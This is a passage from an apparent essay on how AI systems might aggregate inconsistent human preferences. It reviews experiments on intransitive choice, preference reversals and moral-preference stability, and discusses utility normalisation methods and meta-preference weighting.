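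In the breakfast example, the result can depend heavily on which utility functions the designer includes. Toast lost because it scored lowest on every function in the set. If toast is the cheapest breakfast and we add a function that depends only on cost, no other breakfast beats it. Because a single function can block any ranking that the others support, a set with too many functions may give a system almost no guidance. A set with only one function brings back the complete ranking. Whoever chooses the functions therefore keeps much of the influence that pluralists wanted to take from whoever chose the ranking.

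## How inconsistent and unsettled human preferences are

How much an AI system should leave unranked depends partly on how much people have already ranked. Psychologists and economists have tested how much people rank since the 1950s, at first by looking for cycles in their choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Choosing in circles

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners ranked, from best to worst, x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in looks; and z, x, y in wealth. So x beat y on two of the three criteria, as did y against z and z against x. Seventeen students (27%) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

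If students had tossed a coin for each choice, about 25% would have produced a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The 27% rate is therefore close to chance. But coin tosses would have split the cycles about evenly between the two possible directions, and all 17 went in the direction that counting criteria would produce. May concluded that utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. That goes well beyond his evidence, since he had invented the partners to produce a cycle and each student answered only once.

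Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, repeatedly asked people to choose between pairs from a set of five gambles. The gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step cutting the prize by 25 cents and raising the chance of winning by 1/24. Participants saw the chances only as slices of a disc, so small differences were easy to ignore. Tversky expected people to choose by the prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

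He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles like this in their majority choices, and for five of them Tversky's test rejected chance as the explanation.

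Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they were. The number of people who showed them depended heavily on the gambles. Of another 36 students he screened, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning.

### A cycle or a change of mind

Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain the problem with this through a story about a student who meets his advisor three times a week. The advisor chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day, so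 her ranking on any one day is consistent. The cycle appears only when the student combines the three days by taking her majority choice between each pair of places.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker claim, that a person has a consistent ranking at every moment but not always the same one. If P(x, y) is how often she chooses x over y, this implies

P(x, y) + P(y, z) - P(x, z) ≤ 1.

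If someone ranks x above y 90% of the time and y above z 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold, she also ranks x above z. Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so by the same rule he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time. He did so only 15% of the time, but with 20 choices per pair, that is three choices instead of at least six. Regenwetter and colleagues find that chance could easily explain all his violations together (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight participants broke the rule by a statistically significant margin.

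They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both by the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three.

This is good evidence that an apparent cycle need not reflect cyclic preferences, but weak evidence that people have a settled ranking. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also satisfy the inequality, since 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 is well below 1. Regenwetter and colleagues also concede that a model in which people hold cyclic preferences at different moments might fit the same data.

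*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to test whether cycles come mostly from noise. People choose more slowly and less consistently when two options are close in value, so if noise caused most cycles, a typical cycle should include at least one slow choice. The paper reanalyses two earlier experiments on gambles. In the first, participants' majority choices formed about 20 of 95 possible cycles on average, and in 54% of these every choice was faster than the person's own median. In the second, they formed about 47 of 306, and in 90% of these every choice was fast. If speed were unrelated to cycles, at most about one cycle in eight should consist entirely of fast choices.

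That comparison is only a first check. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove conditions under which choices and response times reveal a preference whatever form the noise takes, and they still find many cycles. In the most common kind, a person makes several small trades, such as accepting slightly less money for a slightly better chance of winning it, and then one large trade back to the starting option. An assistant that proposed small trades one at a time could therefore lead someone to an option she would reject if she saw it beside her original one. But a fast choice may come from a crude rule of thumb that she might drop once someone showed her where it led.

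Cycles can also arise from a rule that sounds sensible, such as always picking the die more likely to win. Suppose three dice have the numbers 2, 4 and 9; 1, 6 and 8; and 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five cases out of nine. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choices. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that changing preferences combined with mistakes could also explain those results.

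There is less evidence for cycles outside gambling. Schmidt and Stolpe, in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, allowed for errors in people's decisions and found no substantial or systematic cycles when people compared states of health. Preferences about medical treatment or a chatbot's answers may be less cyclic than preferences among gambles that experimenters designed to produce cycles.

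### When the form of the question changes the answer

Some inconsistencies persist however often people answer. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The men chose between pairs of bets, one with a high chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. They often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other.

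Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed one student about such a reversal. Bet A gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. Bet B gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. Their expected values are about 385 and 386 points. He chose B over A all three times, but bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

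Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the bet's other features. The prize therefore dominates the price they set, while a choice between two bets has no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same effect in an experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so it isn't limited to students in a laboratory.

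Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they are told the chance of survival instead of the equivalent chance of death, and that the order of questions affects survey answers. They also cite studies in which choosing an option made people value it more, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. They conclude that asking about a preference helps to form it.

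The format used to collect preferences may therefore affect what an AI system learns. A developer who asks people to rate each response out of ten might learn a different ranking from one who asks them to compare responses in pairs. A rating, like a price, requires people to put a single response on a scale. But the gambling experiments can't establish whether preferences reverse when people rate text, as they do when people price bets.

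### The same moral question on different days

Surveys that collect moral views for AI systems usually ask each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, instead asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three hard.

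In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no elderly dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 participants after exclusions, people chose A 53% of the time. On average, participants gave their own more frequent answer to this pair 86% of the time. The figures were 86% and 88% for the other two hard pairs and at least 99% for each of the easy ones. Only five participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

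A score of 86% reflects less consistency than it seems to, because the lowest possible score is 50%. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, with independent lapses, will contradict herself 24% of the time when asked the same question twice. An earlier study that Boerstler and colleagues cite found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

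Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the pair above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. On the hard pairs, people changed their answers more when the two patients scored similarly under these weights.

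This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about people who compare AI responses, and it gives some support to the idea that inconsistency reveals how strongly someone prefers one option. It also creates a practical difficulty, because a developer learns most about where a person draws the line from answers to close cases, and those answers are the most likely to change.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session of each person's answers and applied the models to every possible pair of patients. The predictions of two models of the same person matched 80% of the time, while those of models of different people matched 73% of the time. The real gap is probably larger than seven points, so it would be too strong to conclude that people disagree with themselves almost as much as with each other. Fitting a model to a single session adds errors of its own,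 and even when the answers came from a perfectly consistent rule, the predictions of models of different sessions matched only 89% of the time. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, so they probably contained fewer such errors.

These results affect how developers should read disagreement among annotators. If two annotators have the same leanings and each gives her usual answer 86% of the time, they will agree in only

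0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

of cases. Disagreement in the other 24% would then reflect no difference in values at all. Boerstler and colleagues note that researchers often measure agreement between raters but have paid little attention to whether a rater agrees with herself. Without the second figure, a developer can't tell how much of the first comes from pluralism and how much from wavering.

The participants were few and mostly American, and they had nothing at stake. The researchers excluded more than a third of each study's recruits for giving too few answers. Transplant doctors or patients might answer more consistently, or they might be inconsistent about different cases.

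### What people choose and what they say they want

A dieter who says she wants to be slim but orders bacon gives conflicting evidence about her preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe a common form of this conflict, in which people plan to pass up a smaller, earlier reward for a larger, later one while both are distant, but take the smaller one when it is close. A system that learned from the dieter's plans would reach a different conclusion about her preferences than one that learned from her actions, even though she had received no new information.

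People may also misjudge the reasons for their choices. Women and their parents rate physical attractiveness below other qualities in a potential partner for the woman, but Fugère (2025) proposes that it influences their choices more than they realise. If so, asking people how much each criterion should count would give a system the wrong weights for predicting whom they choose, though it might still give the weights they would like to use.

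The same ambiguity affects any comparison between what users click on and what they say they want to see. Suppose someone clicks on angry political posts but says in a survey that she wants fewer of them. She may wish she were less drawn to anger, which would be a meta-preference. She may enjoy the posts but give the answer that sounds respectable. Or she may have no wish to change her desires, but click out of curiosity because she overestimates how much she will like the posts.

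Her clicks and her survey answer are both evidence about which posts she wants. To learn about her meta-preferences, a researcher would have to ask something further, such as whether she would still want the angry posts removed if she could keep enjoying them without any harm. A gap between what she says and what she does is a good reason to ask, but a stated preference isn't always the higher-order one. Collecting more clicks can't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors.

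### How often majorities should cycle

A group's ranking can contain a cycle even if every member's ranking is consistent, as with the nine voters. To judge whether cycles are surprisingly frequent, a researcher needs to know how often they would occur by chance. *Voting Anomalies, the Number of Voters, and the Number of Alternatives* (Kelly, 1974) studies the usual baseline, in which every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. With three voters and three options, there are 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. Other assumptions give very different figures.

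| How people's answers arise (three options) | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Three voters, all six rankings equally likely | 5.6% |
| A very large number of voters, all six rankings equally likely | 8.8% |
| Three voters, only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, equally likely | 22.2% |
| Any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences | 0% |
| Different people judge each pair, and every majority is a coin toss | 25% |

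Real voters don't draw rankings at random. Cycles should be rarer than the random baseline when voters broadly agree or when one issue, such as caution, dominates, but cycles could be more common when people weigh several criteria, as May's students did.

The last row matters for AI training because different annotators often judge different pairs. If annotators are also evenly divided, small samples will produce many cycles that wouldn't appear if everyone ranked all the responses. Regenwetter and colleagues similarly warn about choices close to 50-50. A developer who finds a cycle in annotation data should therefore check the size of the majorities before concluding that the cycle reflects what people want.

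In theory, majority cycles are a greater problem when options differ in several ways at once. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that the cycles then generally extend to nearly all options, so a sequence of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. A chatbot's policy can vary in caution, length, tone and much else, so someone who controlled the order of votes might have great power over the result. But the theorem only shows that such sequences exist, and a group that votes only once on a few policies may never encounter a cycle.

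### Noise, construction or indeterminacy

If people's answers vary around a settled preference, a system can average them, whether it uses Armstrong's weights or a voting rule. Larger samples make the average more reliable. In the hard kidney pair above, 53% of answers favoured patient A. If the 52 participants waver independently, asking each of them once would put patient B ahead roughly one time in four. With 5,200 similar participants, this would almost never happen. An assistant that serves one person can get the same reliability only by asking that person repeatedly.

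Averaging doesn't help with the student who bid more for one bet but chose the other, because his bids were consistent with each other and so were his choices. His average preference would depend on how often the system asked him to bid and how often it asked him to choose. Using one standard format for Armstrong's hypothetical questions would make the weights consistent but not more accurate.

Advocates of idealised reflection can reply that people would correct such conflicts if they noticed them. When Tversky explained transitivity to his participants, they said they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. They may have valued consistency, which would give an extrapolating system some reason to remove their cycles. But someone with cyclic preferences among a, b and c could make them consistent by giving up any one of three comparisons, and her wish for consistency doesn't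 determine which one the system should drop.

People who favor leaving some options unranked can cite the kidney study, in which participants took longer over the answers they later reversed. Some may have wavered because they thought the patients' claims almost equal, and others because they had no way to weigh years of life against years of waiting. Gustafsson's souring test could separate these explanations, for example by taking a month off the life one patient would gain and checking whether people still wavered. The study's repeated pairs can't be used for this because their features never changed, but a developer could add a few slightly altered pairs to the same kind of survey.

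## Putting different preferences on one scale

Someone deciding which of two patients gets a kidney has to judge how many years of waiting are worth a year of life. A system that adds preferences together needs a similar exchange rate between all of them, but utility functions don't provide one.

Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, ask an assistant to order dinner. Ana gives curry 3 and pasta 1, while Ben gives curry 0 and pasta 1. If the assistant adds their scores, curry wins 3 to 2. Multiplying Ben's scores by ten would describe his preferences just as well, but pasta would then win 11 to 3. The same thing can happen when an assistant adds one person's utility functions for pleasure and health.

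### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Suppose that the preferences of every member of a group satisfy expected utility theory, and that the group's own preferences do too. Suppose also that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, and is indifferent where they are all indifferent. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice, the group's utility function must be

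W = Σ aᵢ · Uᵢ,

where Uᵢ is the utility function of person i and aᵢ is a weight that is not negative.

If each member's expected utility is the same under two gambles, the gambles must be equally good for the group, so W can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of its values under the two, and the same must be true of W. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, possibly plus a constant, has this property.

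The theorem does not determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the theorem allows some people to count for more than others, and that counting everyone equally takes a further assumption. That assumption has no meaning until the units of each person's utility are fixed. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, we have to divide his weight by ten to keep the group's preferences the same, so weights that were equal become unequal.

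Harsanyi also described an impartial observer who chooses as if she were equally likely to be anyone, which leads her to maximise average utility. But to do this she has to compare being Ana with being Ben, so she already needs the common scale.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount Amartya Sen's criticism that Harsanyi's results are hardly relevant to social ethics. One reason for doubt is that Harsanyi's utilities describe people's attitudes to gambles, which may not match how well off they are. Suppose Ana and Ben both dislike risk, and each one's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ana has a well-being of 100 and Ben has 0, their total utility is 10. If they have 36 each, it is 12. The equal split therefore has the higher total utility, even though its total well-being is only 72 rather than 100.

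### Min-max and variance

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right has the same difficulty. Suppose she gives a 99% probability to the theory that only average welfare matters and 1% to the theory that only total welfare matters. She can fill an empty universe with one person at welfare 10 or a thousand people at welfare 5. If she multiplies each theory's value by its probability and adds the results, the first option scores 10 and the second about 55, so the theory she almost rejects determines her choice. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this calculation systematically favours total welfare and some related views as the number of lives at stake grows.

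If someone is unsure whether total or average welfare matters, the result of combining the two theories depends on how she matches up their units. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) observe that total welfare will decide almost every real choice if she treats the theories as agreeing about worlds with one person, while average welfare will if she treats them as agreeing about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. They therefore look for a normalisation method, a rule for putting different utility functions on one scale before combining them.

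Min-max normalisation, also called range normalisation, gives every function's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

U′ = (U - min U) / (max U - min U).

Variance normalisation divides each function by its standard deviation, which measures how far its values typically lie from their average:

U′ = U / sd(U).

These two methods can lead to different choices. The following functions could belong to two people or to two concerns of one person.

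| Option | U₁ | U₂ | Total with min-max | Total with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so min-max scaling doesn't change them and option 2 wins. The standard deviations are about 0.39 for U₁ and 0.49 for U₂. Dividing each function by its standard deviation increases the weight of U₁ relative to U₂ by 25%, which is enough for option 1 to win.

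Min-max assumes that the difference between the worst and best options matters equally to everyone, wherever the other options fall. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this gives too much influence to views that sort everything into two categories. They imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Min-max makes the difference between lying and not lying as large as the whole utilitarian range, and saving her family covers only a tiny part of that range. Min-max would therefore have her tell the truth even if she were only 0.000001% confident in the second theory.

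Variance normalisation assumes instead that each function's overall spread of values matters equally. The argument for it is that functions with equal variance are equally far from having no influence on the choice. A function has no influence if it gives every option the same value. If we treat a function's values as coordinates, its straight-line distance from the nearest such flat function is proportional to its standard deviation. But if we measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports min-max.

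Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also ask how much better a person's choices would become, by a theory's own standard, if she became very slightly more confident in that theory. Under certain assumptions about the choices she might face, only variance normalisation makes this gain the same for every theory. They tentatively conclude that it is the best of the methods based on statistical properties.

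### Copies, irrelevant details and repeated choices

Armstrong took part in the same project but thought it had failed in a sense, because no method was better than the others in every way. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he finds that min-max has the best formal properties, though he worries that caring about the worst outcome invites extortion.

Min-max has the advantage that copies of an option don't affect it. Suppose someone lists option 1 twice in the example above. The standard deviations become about 0.46 and 0.47, so option 1 scores 2.17 and option 2 scores 2.34, and variance normalisation switches from option 1 to option 2. Splitting the original's weight between the two copies would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide whether, for example, near-duplicate chatbot responses count as copies.

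Variance can also depend on details that everyone considers irrelevant. Suppose a person can choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0, which gives a variance of 0.25. Now suppose she first learns whether a document is in blue or black ink, each equally likely, and can base her choice on the colour. Her four possible plans have expected values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with a variance of only 0.125. If one utility function depends mostly on this decision and another depends mostly on other decisions, letting her plan depend on the ink colour gives the first function more weight.

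Min-max rewards exaggeration, however. If U₁ belonged to Ana, she could turn her loss into a tie by reporting that option 2 was worth 0 to her instead of 0.1. Variance normalisation gives some protection because pushing values to the extremes increases the spread and so lowers their weight. But Armstrong notes that under every method, lying helps in some situations.

A designer must also decide whether to calculate the scale afresh for each decision or once for all the decisions a person might face. Calculating it afresh is easier but produces cycles. Suppose someone gives a 40% probability to a theory that ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, 30% to one that ranks them A, C, B, and 30% to one that ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, any method that calculates the scale afresh gives 1 to each theory's preferred option and 0 to the other, so the choice becomes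 a vote weighted by probability. B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

A single scale for all decisions avoids this. It also lets a choice about lying matter greatly on one theory and hardly at all on another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer it for these reasons, but concede that a decision-maker will often have little idea where an option falls among everything she might ever choose.

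### A worked example from population ethics

Armstrong used min-max in an example about someone who has hardly thought about population ethics. She vaguely prefers total utilitarianism (the view that more total welfare is always better) and has some egalitarian preferences. She also has many judgements about particular cases, drawn from history, books and films, and she likes simple theories.

The system predicts how she would react to arguments she hasn't heard. One is the mere addition argument, which leads, through steps like Eckersley's, to the "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The system predicts that she would accept the logic but recoil from the conclusion.

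Armstrong lets her liking for simplicity add to the weight of total utilitarianism, because she finds the mere addition argument persuasive. But the argument doesn't work on egalitarian assumptions, so he counts only part of that liking, according to how her weight divides between the two theories. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose total utilitarianism has a weight of 3, egalitarianism 2, her judgements about cases 4 and simplicity 1. Total utilitarianism has three-fifths of the weight of the two theories, so it gains 0.6. The result is

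U = 3.6 · T + 2 · E + 4 · C,

where T, E and C are the utility functions for total welfare, equality and the cases, each on a min-max scale. Armstrong expects C to be mostly prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

Armstrong thinks this sum would favour worlds that do reasonably well on all three terms. A large gain in total welfare would outweigh a little more inequality, but maximising one term would not make up for sacrificing the others. A reader pointed out that a sum doesn't guarantee such a compromise. If each term rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, the system does best by putting nearly everything into the term with the highest return. Armstrong agreed that a smooth minimum would handle this better.

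He also acknowledged that some of his choices were arbitrary. He picked arguments that philosophers find important, and he tested the mere addition argument against each theory separately. The argument fails on a mixture of the two theories, so testing it against her combined view would have given total utilitarianism no extra weight.

### Whose best and worst, and when

To apply min-max, the system has to know the best and worst outcomes the person could bring about. Wei Dai asked whether this meant what a real human could achieve or what an agent with unlimited capabilities could. Suppose one function measures total pleasure. A human might control about one eight-billionth of the universe's resources, so an agent who controlled all of them could achieve eight billion times as much pleasure. On a function with steeply diminishing returns, the same agent might do only 2 or 100 times better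 than a human. Using the unlimited agent's range instead of the human's would therefore cut the relative weight of total pleasure by a factor of at least 80 million.

Armstrong first replied that either range would do, then corrected himself and chose the human one. Dai objected that an AI system would then learn different values from two people who differed only in ability. Armstrong answered that the range for a given function should measure how much its value changes depending on whether the person works for it or against it. If the person is about to program a powerful AI system, the difference is huge, and the method should include it. Two people with equally powerful AI systems would then have much the same range, but it would be close to the unlimited range that Armstrong had just rejected.

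The result also depends on when the system normalises the functions. In Armstrong's example, what happens tomorrow determines whether one function has a value of 1 or 0, and afterwards nothing can change it by more than one ten-billionth. If the system waited two days, only that tiny range would remain, and normalising would multiply the function's weight by billions. Armstrong therefore wanted to normalise only once, at a fixed time.

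Dai thought people would almost certainly regret doing so, which suggested to him that something was wrong with the idea. He preferred to keep options open, and suggested presenting the method as a second-best option for people under pressure to choose. Armstrong replied that any method based on differences in future value has this problem, and that choosing an idealised moment in the past would still mean choosing a moment. He considered measuring how strongly a person approves of particular outcomes instead, but this would preserve people's tendency to react to small and enormous harms in much the same way.

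Dai's objection about timing seems right to me if min-max is meant to describe what someone values, because her values need not change over those two days.

### Bargaining without a shared unit

John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, doesn't require a shared unit. It starts from a fallback point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree, and picks the outcome that maximises the product of their gains:

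(U₁ - d₁) · (U₂ - d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two sides' utilities at the fallback point. Multiplying U₂ and d₂ by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

Suppose the two sides in the five-option example can agree on a lottery, and the fallback is option 4, which is worth 0 to both. The product is highest if the lottery picks option 1 with probability 4/9 (44%) and option 2 with probability 5/9. If the fallback is instead a coin toss between options 3 and 4, U₂ starts at 0.5 while U₁ still starts at 0, and the chance of option 1 falls to about 19%. A side can therefore gain by arranging a fallback that is better for itself or worse for its opponent. In the case that Yudkowsky credits to Cederborg, a cruel minority could extort everyone else this way.

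The result of Nash's method also implies a comparison between the functions. With option 4 as the fallback, the agreed lottery gives U₁ a gain of 0.5 and U₂ a gain of about 0.56. The same lottery maximises 2 · U₁ + 1.8 · U₂, where each function's weight is 1 divided by its gain. Armstrong therefore classes Nash's method as a "collective normalisation", in which the scale for one function depends on the others.

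Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) proposes another collective method. It picks one of the utility functions at random, according to their probabilities, and follows that function's favourite policy. It calculates the average value this gives each function, then divides each function by the gap between that average and its best possible value. Adding copies of an option doesn't change the result, but the probabilities count twice. If two functions with different favourite policies have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the first gets its favourite policy nine times as often, so its gap is smaller and its scaled values are larger. The final sum then multiplies by the probabilities again, which turns an advantage of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1.

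Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament replaces the formula with bargaining between delegates. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability that it is correct. In Toby Newberry and Ord's version, delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, so even a majority has reason to bargain with a minority.

Suppose two theories have equal numbers of delegates in a parliament. On one theory, animal welfare matters far more than tax policy, and on the other it matters far less. The delegates can trade votes so that each side wins on its main issue, and they only need to compare the issues by their own theory's standards. But equal seats give a theory on which hardly anything matters the same bargaining power as one on which a great deal does. By allocating seats, the parliament's designer has therefore decided how the two theories' scales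 compare. The designer must also decide whether two similar theories count as one or two, and what happens if the delegates can't agree.

### From the total to the worst-off

A designer who has a common scale still has to decide how to treat people who lose out. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, consider how to combine many citizens' value systems, each a set of values together with preferences among them. Their general formula picks the value system v that minimises

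(Σ d(v, vᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where d(v, vᵢ) is the distance between v and citizen i's value system. With p = 1, the formula minimises the total distance. As p rises, large distances count for more, and at p = ∞ only the distance to the worst-off citizen matters.

Suppose nine residents want to spend 10% of a town's budget on ramps and other accessibility work, and one resident, who uses a wheelchair, wants to spend 60%. The combined preference is 10% with p = 1, 15% with p = 2, 22.5% with p = 3 and 35% with p = ∞. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 when people largely agree and turnout is representative, and a higher p to protect minorities or correct for low turnout among poorer residents. They concede that an intermediate p is hard to choose.

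The formula also treats the same distance as equally bad for everyone. Ten percentage points may matter far more to the wheelchair user than to her neighbours, and changing p doesn't account for this. In the general framework, each value rates actions from -1 to 1, so the scale depends on fixed end points, much as it does with min-max. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest measuring distance by how much the resulting decisions differ, for example by which projects get funding. This ties the scale to something people can observe, but it doesn't show how much each person cares about a project.

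### Whether the scale can be more than a convention

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain that a normalisation method can have different aims. It may be meant to describe how strongly people really care. It may instead be meant to set a fair scale, however strongly people really care, so that someone with extremely intense preferences can't dominate everyone else. Or it may be meant to provide a workable scale when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Only the first aim needs support from evidence about people's preferences.

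Such evidence could exist for one person. Suppose the dieter would give up two desserts for one restful evening, and three restful evenings for a visit from a friend. If these trade-offs reflect a real scale, she should give up about six desserts for the visit, allowing for diminishing returns. A researcher could check whether such rates are consistent with each other and with what she would pay. The researcher could also measure her response times, since she should take longest to choose when the scale implies that two options are nearly equal. If all three measures agreed, the scale would describe something about her, and min-max and variance would be rough substitutes for it.

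Different ways of measuring preferences will probably agree only in part. A student Lichtenstein interviewed put a higher price on one bet but chose the other. Surveys also find that the amount people will pay for something often differs from the amount they would accept to give it up.

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets min-max normalisation as the amount of utility someone would pay to take control of a decision from an enemy who wanted the worst for her. Most of the other methods have similar interpretations, though variance normalisation and Nash bargaining don't seem to. But a payment in someone's own utility has the same arbitrary unit as the function it is meant to scale, so willingness to pay also needs a currency.

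A reader of Armstrong's earlier post suggested giving $1 the same value on every theory. This could go badly wrong for a theory on which money hardly matters, so he proposed using a small share of everything a person owns instead. He then noticed another problem with theories that have diminishing returns to money. The fewer dollars such a theory receives, the more each dollar is worth on it, so equalising the value of a dollar lowers the theory's weight. It then receives even less, and eventually nothing. He still thought the approach sensible for learning a person's values, but not for deciding between moral theories.

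Behavior is weaker evidence for comparing preferences between people than within one person, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his choices, trade-offs or payments. If Ana offers $50 for curry and Ben offers $5 for pasta, she may care more or just be richer. Answering faster could also mean either that she cares more or that she reads faster. Observers can make reasonable guesses from what they know about both people, and Harsanyi thought that better factual information would give the weights a more objective basis. But any such guess relies on an assumption about what makes two people alike.

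Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, argues that economists should study happiness instead of preferences and accept comparisons between people. Happiness does seem easier to compare than strength of preference, for example when one man is being tortured and another is enjoying a television programme. Happiness might provide a real common scale, but a system that used it would no longer be adding up preferences, since Ben may want pasta even if curry would make him happier.

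## Making the process stop when preferences refer to one another

A common scale lets a system weigh the dieter's love of bacon against her wish to be slim. But she also has meta-preferences, which are preferences about how much such preferences should count, and some of these refer to each other. Armstrong's 2019 agenda avoids most of this circularity by applying each meta-preference only to the preferences below it. He would give meta-preferences more influence over their own synthesis if someone found a method that always reached a synthesis and did not artificially boost some preferences through feedback.

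Two preferences are enough to break both conditions, as the dieter's opposed ideals of discipline and enjoyment show when each has an original weight of 10. In each round, the system updates both weights. For each ideal, it multiplies the other ideal's current weight by the other ideal's endorsement of it, adds the result to the original weight, and replaces any negative total with zero. Each ideal fully opposes the other, with an endorsement of -1, so the weights alternate between (10, 10) and (0, 0) forever.

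Now suppose she has ideals of discipline and tidiness that each start with a weight of 10 and fully support each other. Their weights rise to (20, 20), then (30, 30), and so on without limit. Her love of bacon also has a weight of 10, but no other preference supports it. Its share of the total weight falls from a third to a fifth after one round, and eventually to almost nothing, even though she has learned nothing new about bacon.

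The problem is that a preference can increase its own weight through another preference. Discipline adds weight to tidiness, and the heavier tidiness then adds more weight to discipline. A rise from 10 to 20 isn't a fault in itself, because meta-preferences are supposed to change weights. Armstrong's 2018 formalism stops preferences from reinforcing themselves directly by setting every preference's endorsement of itself to zero, but a loop through a second preference has the same effect.

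### Levels and orderings

With strict levels, the system works from the top down and calculates each weight once. If discipline is above enjoyment, discipline keeps its weight of 10 and reduces enjoyment's weight to 0. In the friendly pair, the higher ideal stays at 10 and raises the lower one to 20. The process always stops, and no ideal's support can return to it.

Ranking one preference above another works well when only one of them is about the other. The dieter's wish to care less about her looks is about her wish to be slim, but her wish to be slim has no bearing on what she should wish for. Discipline and enjoyment, however, each oppose the other. Putting discipline on top settles the conflict in its favour and ignores her view that enjoyment should count against it.

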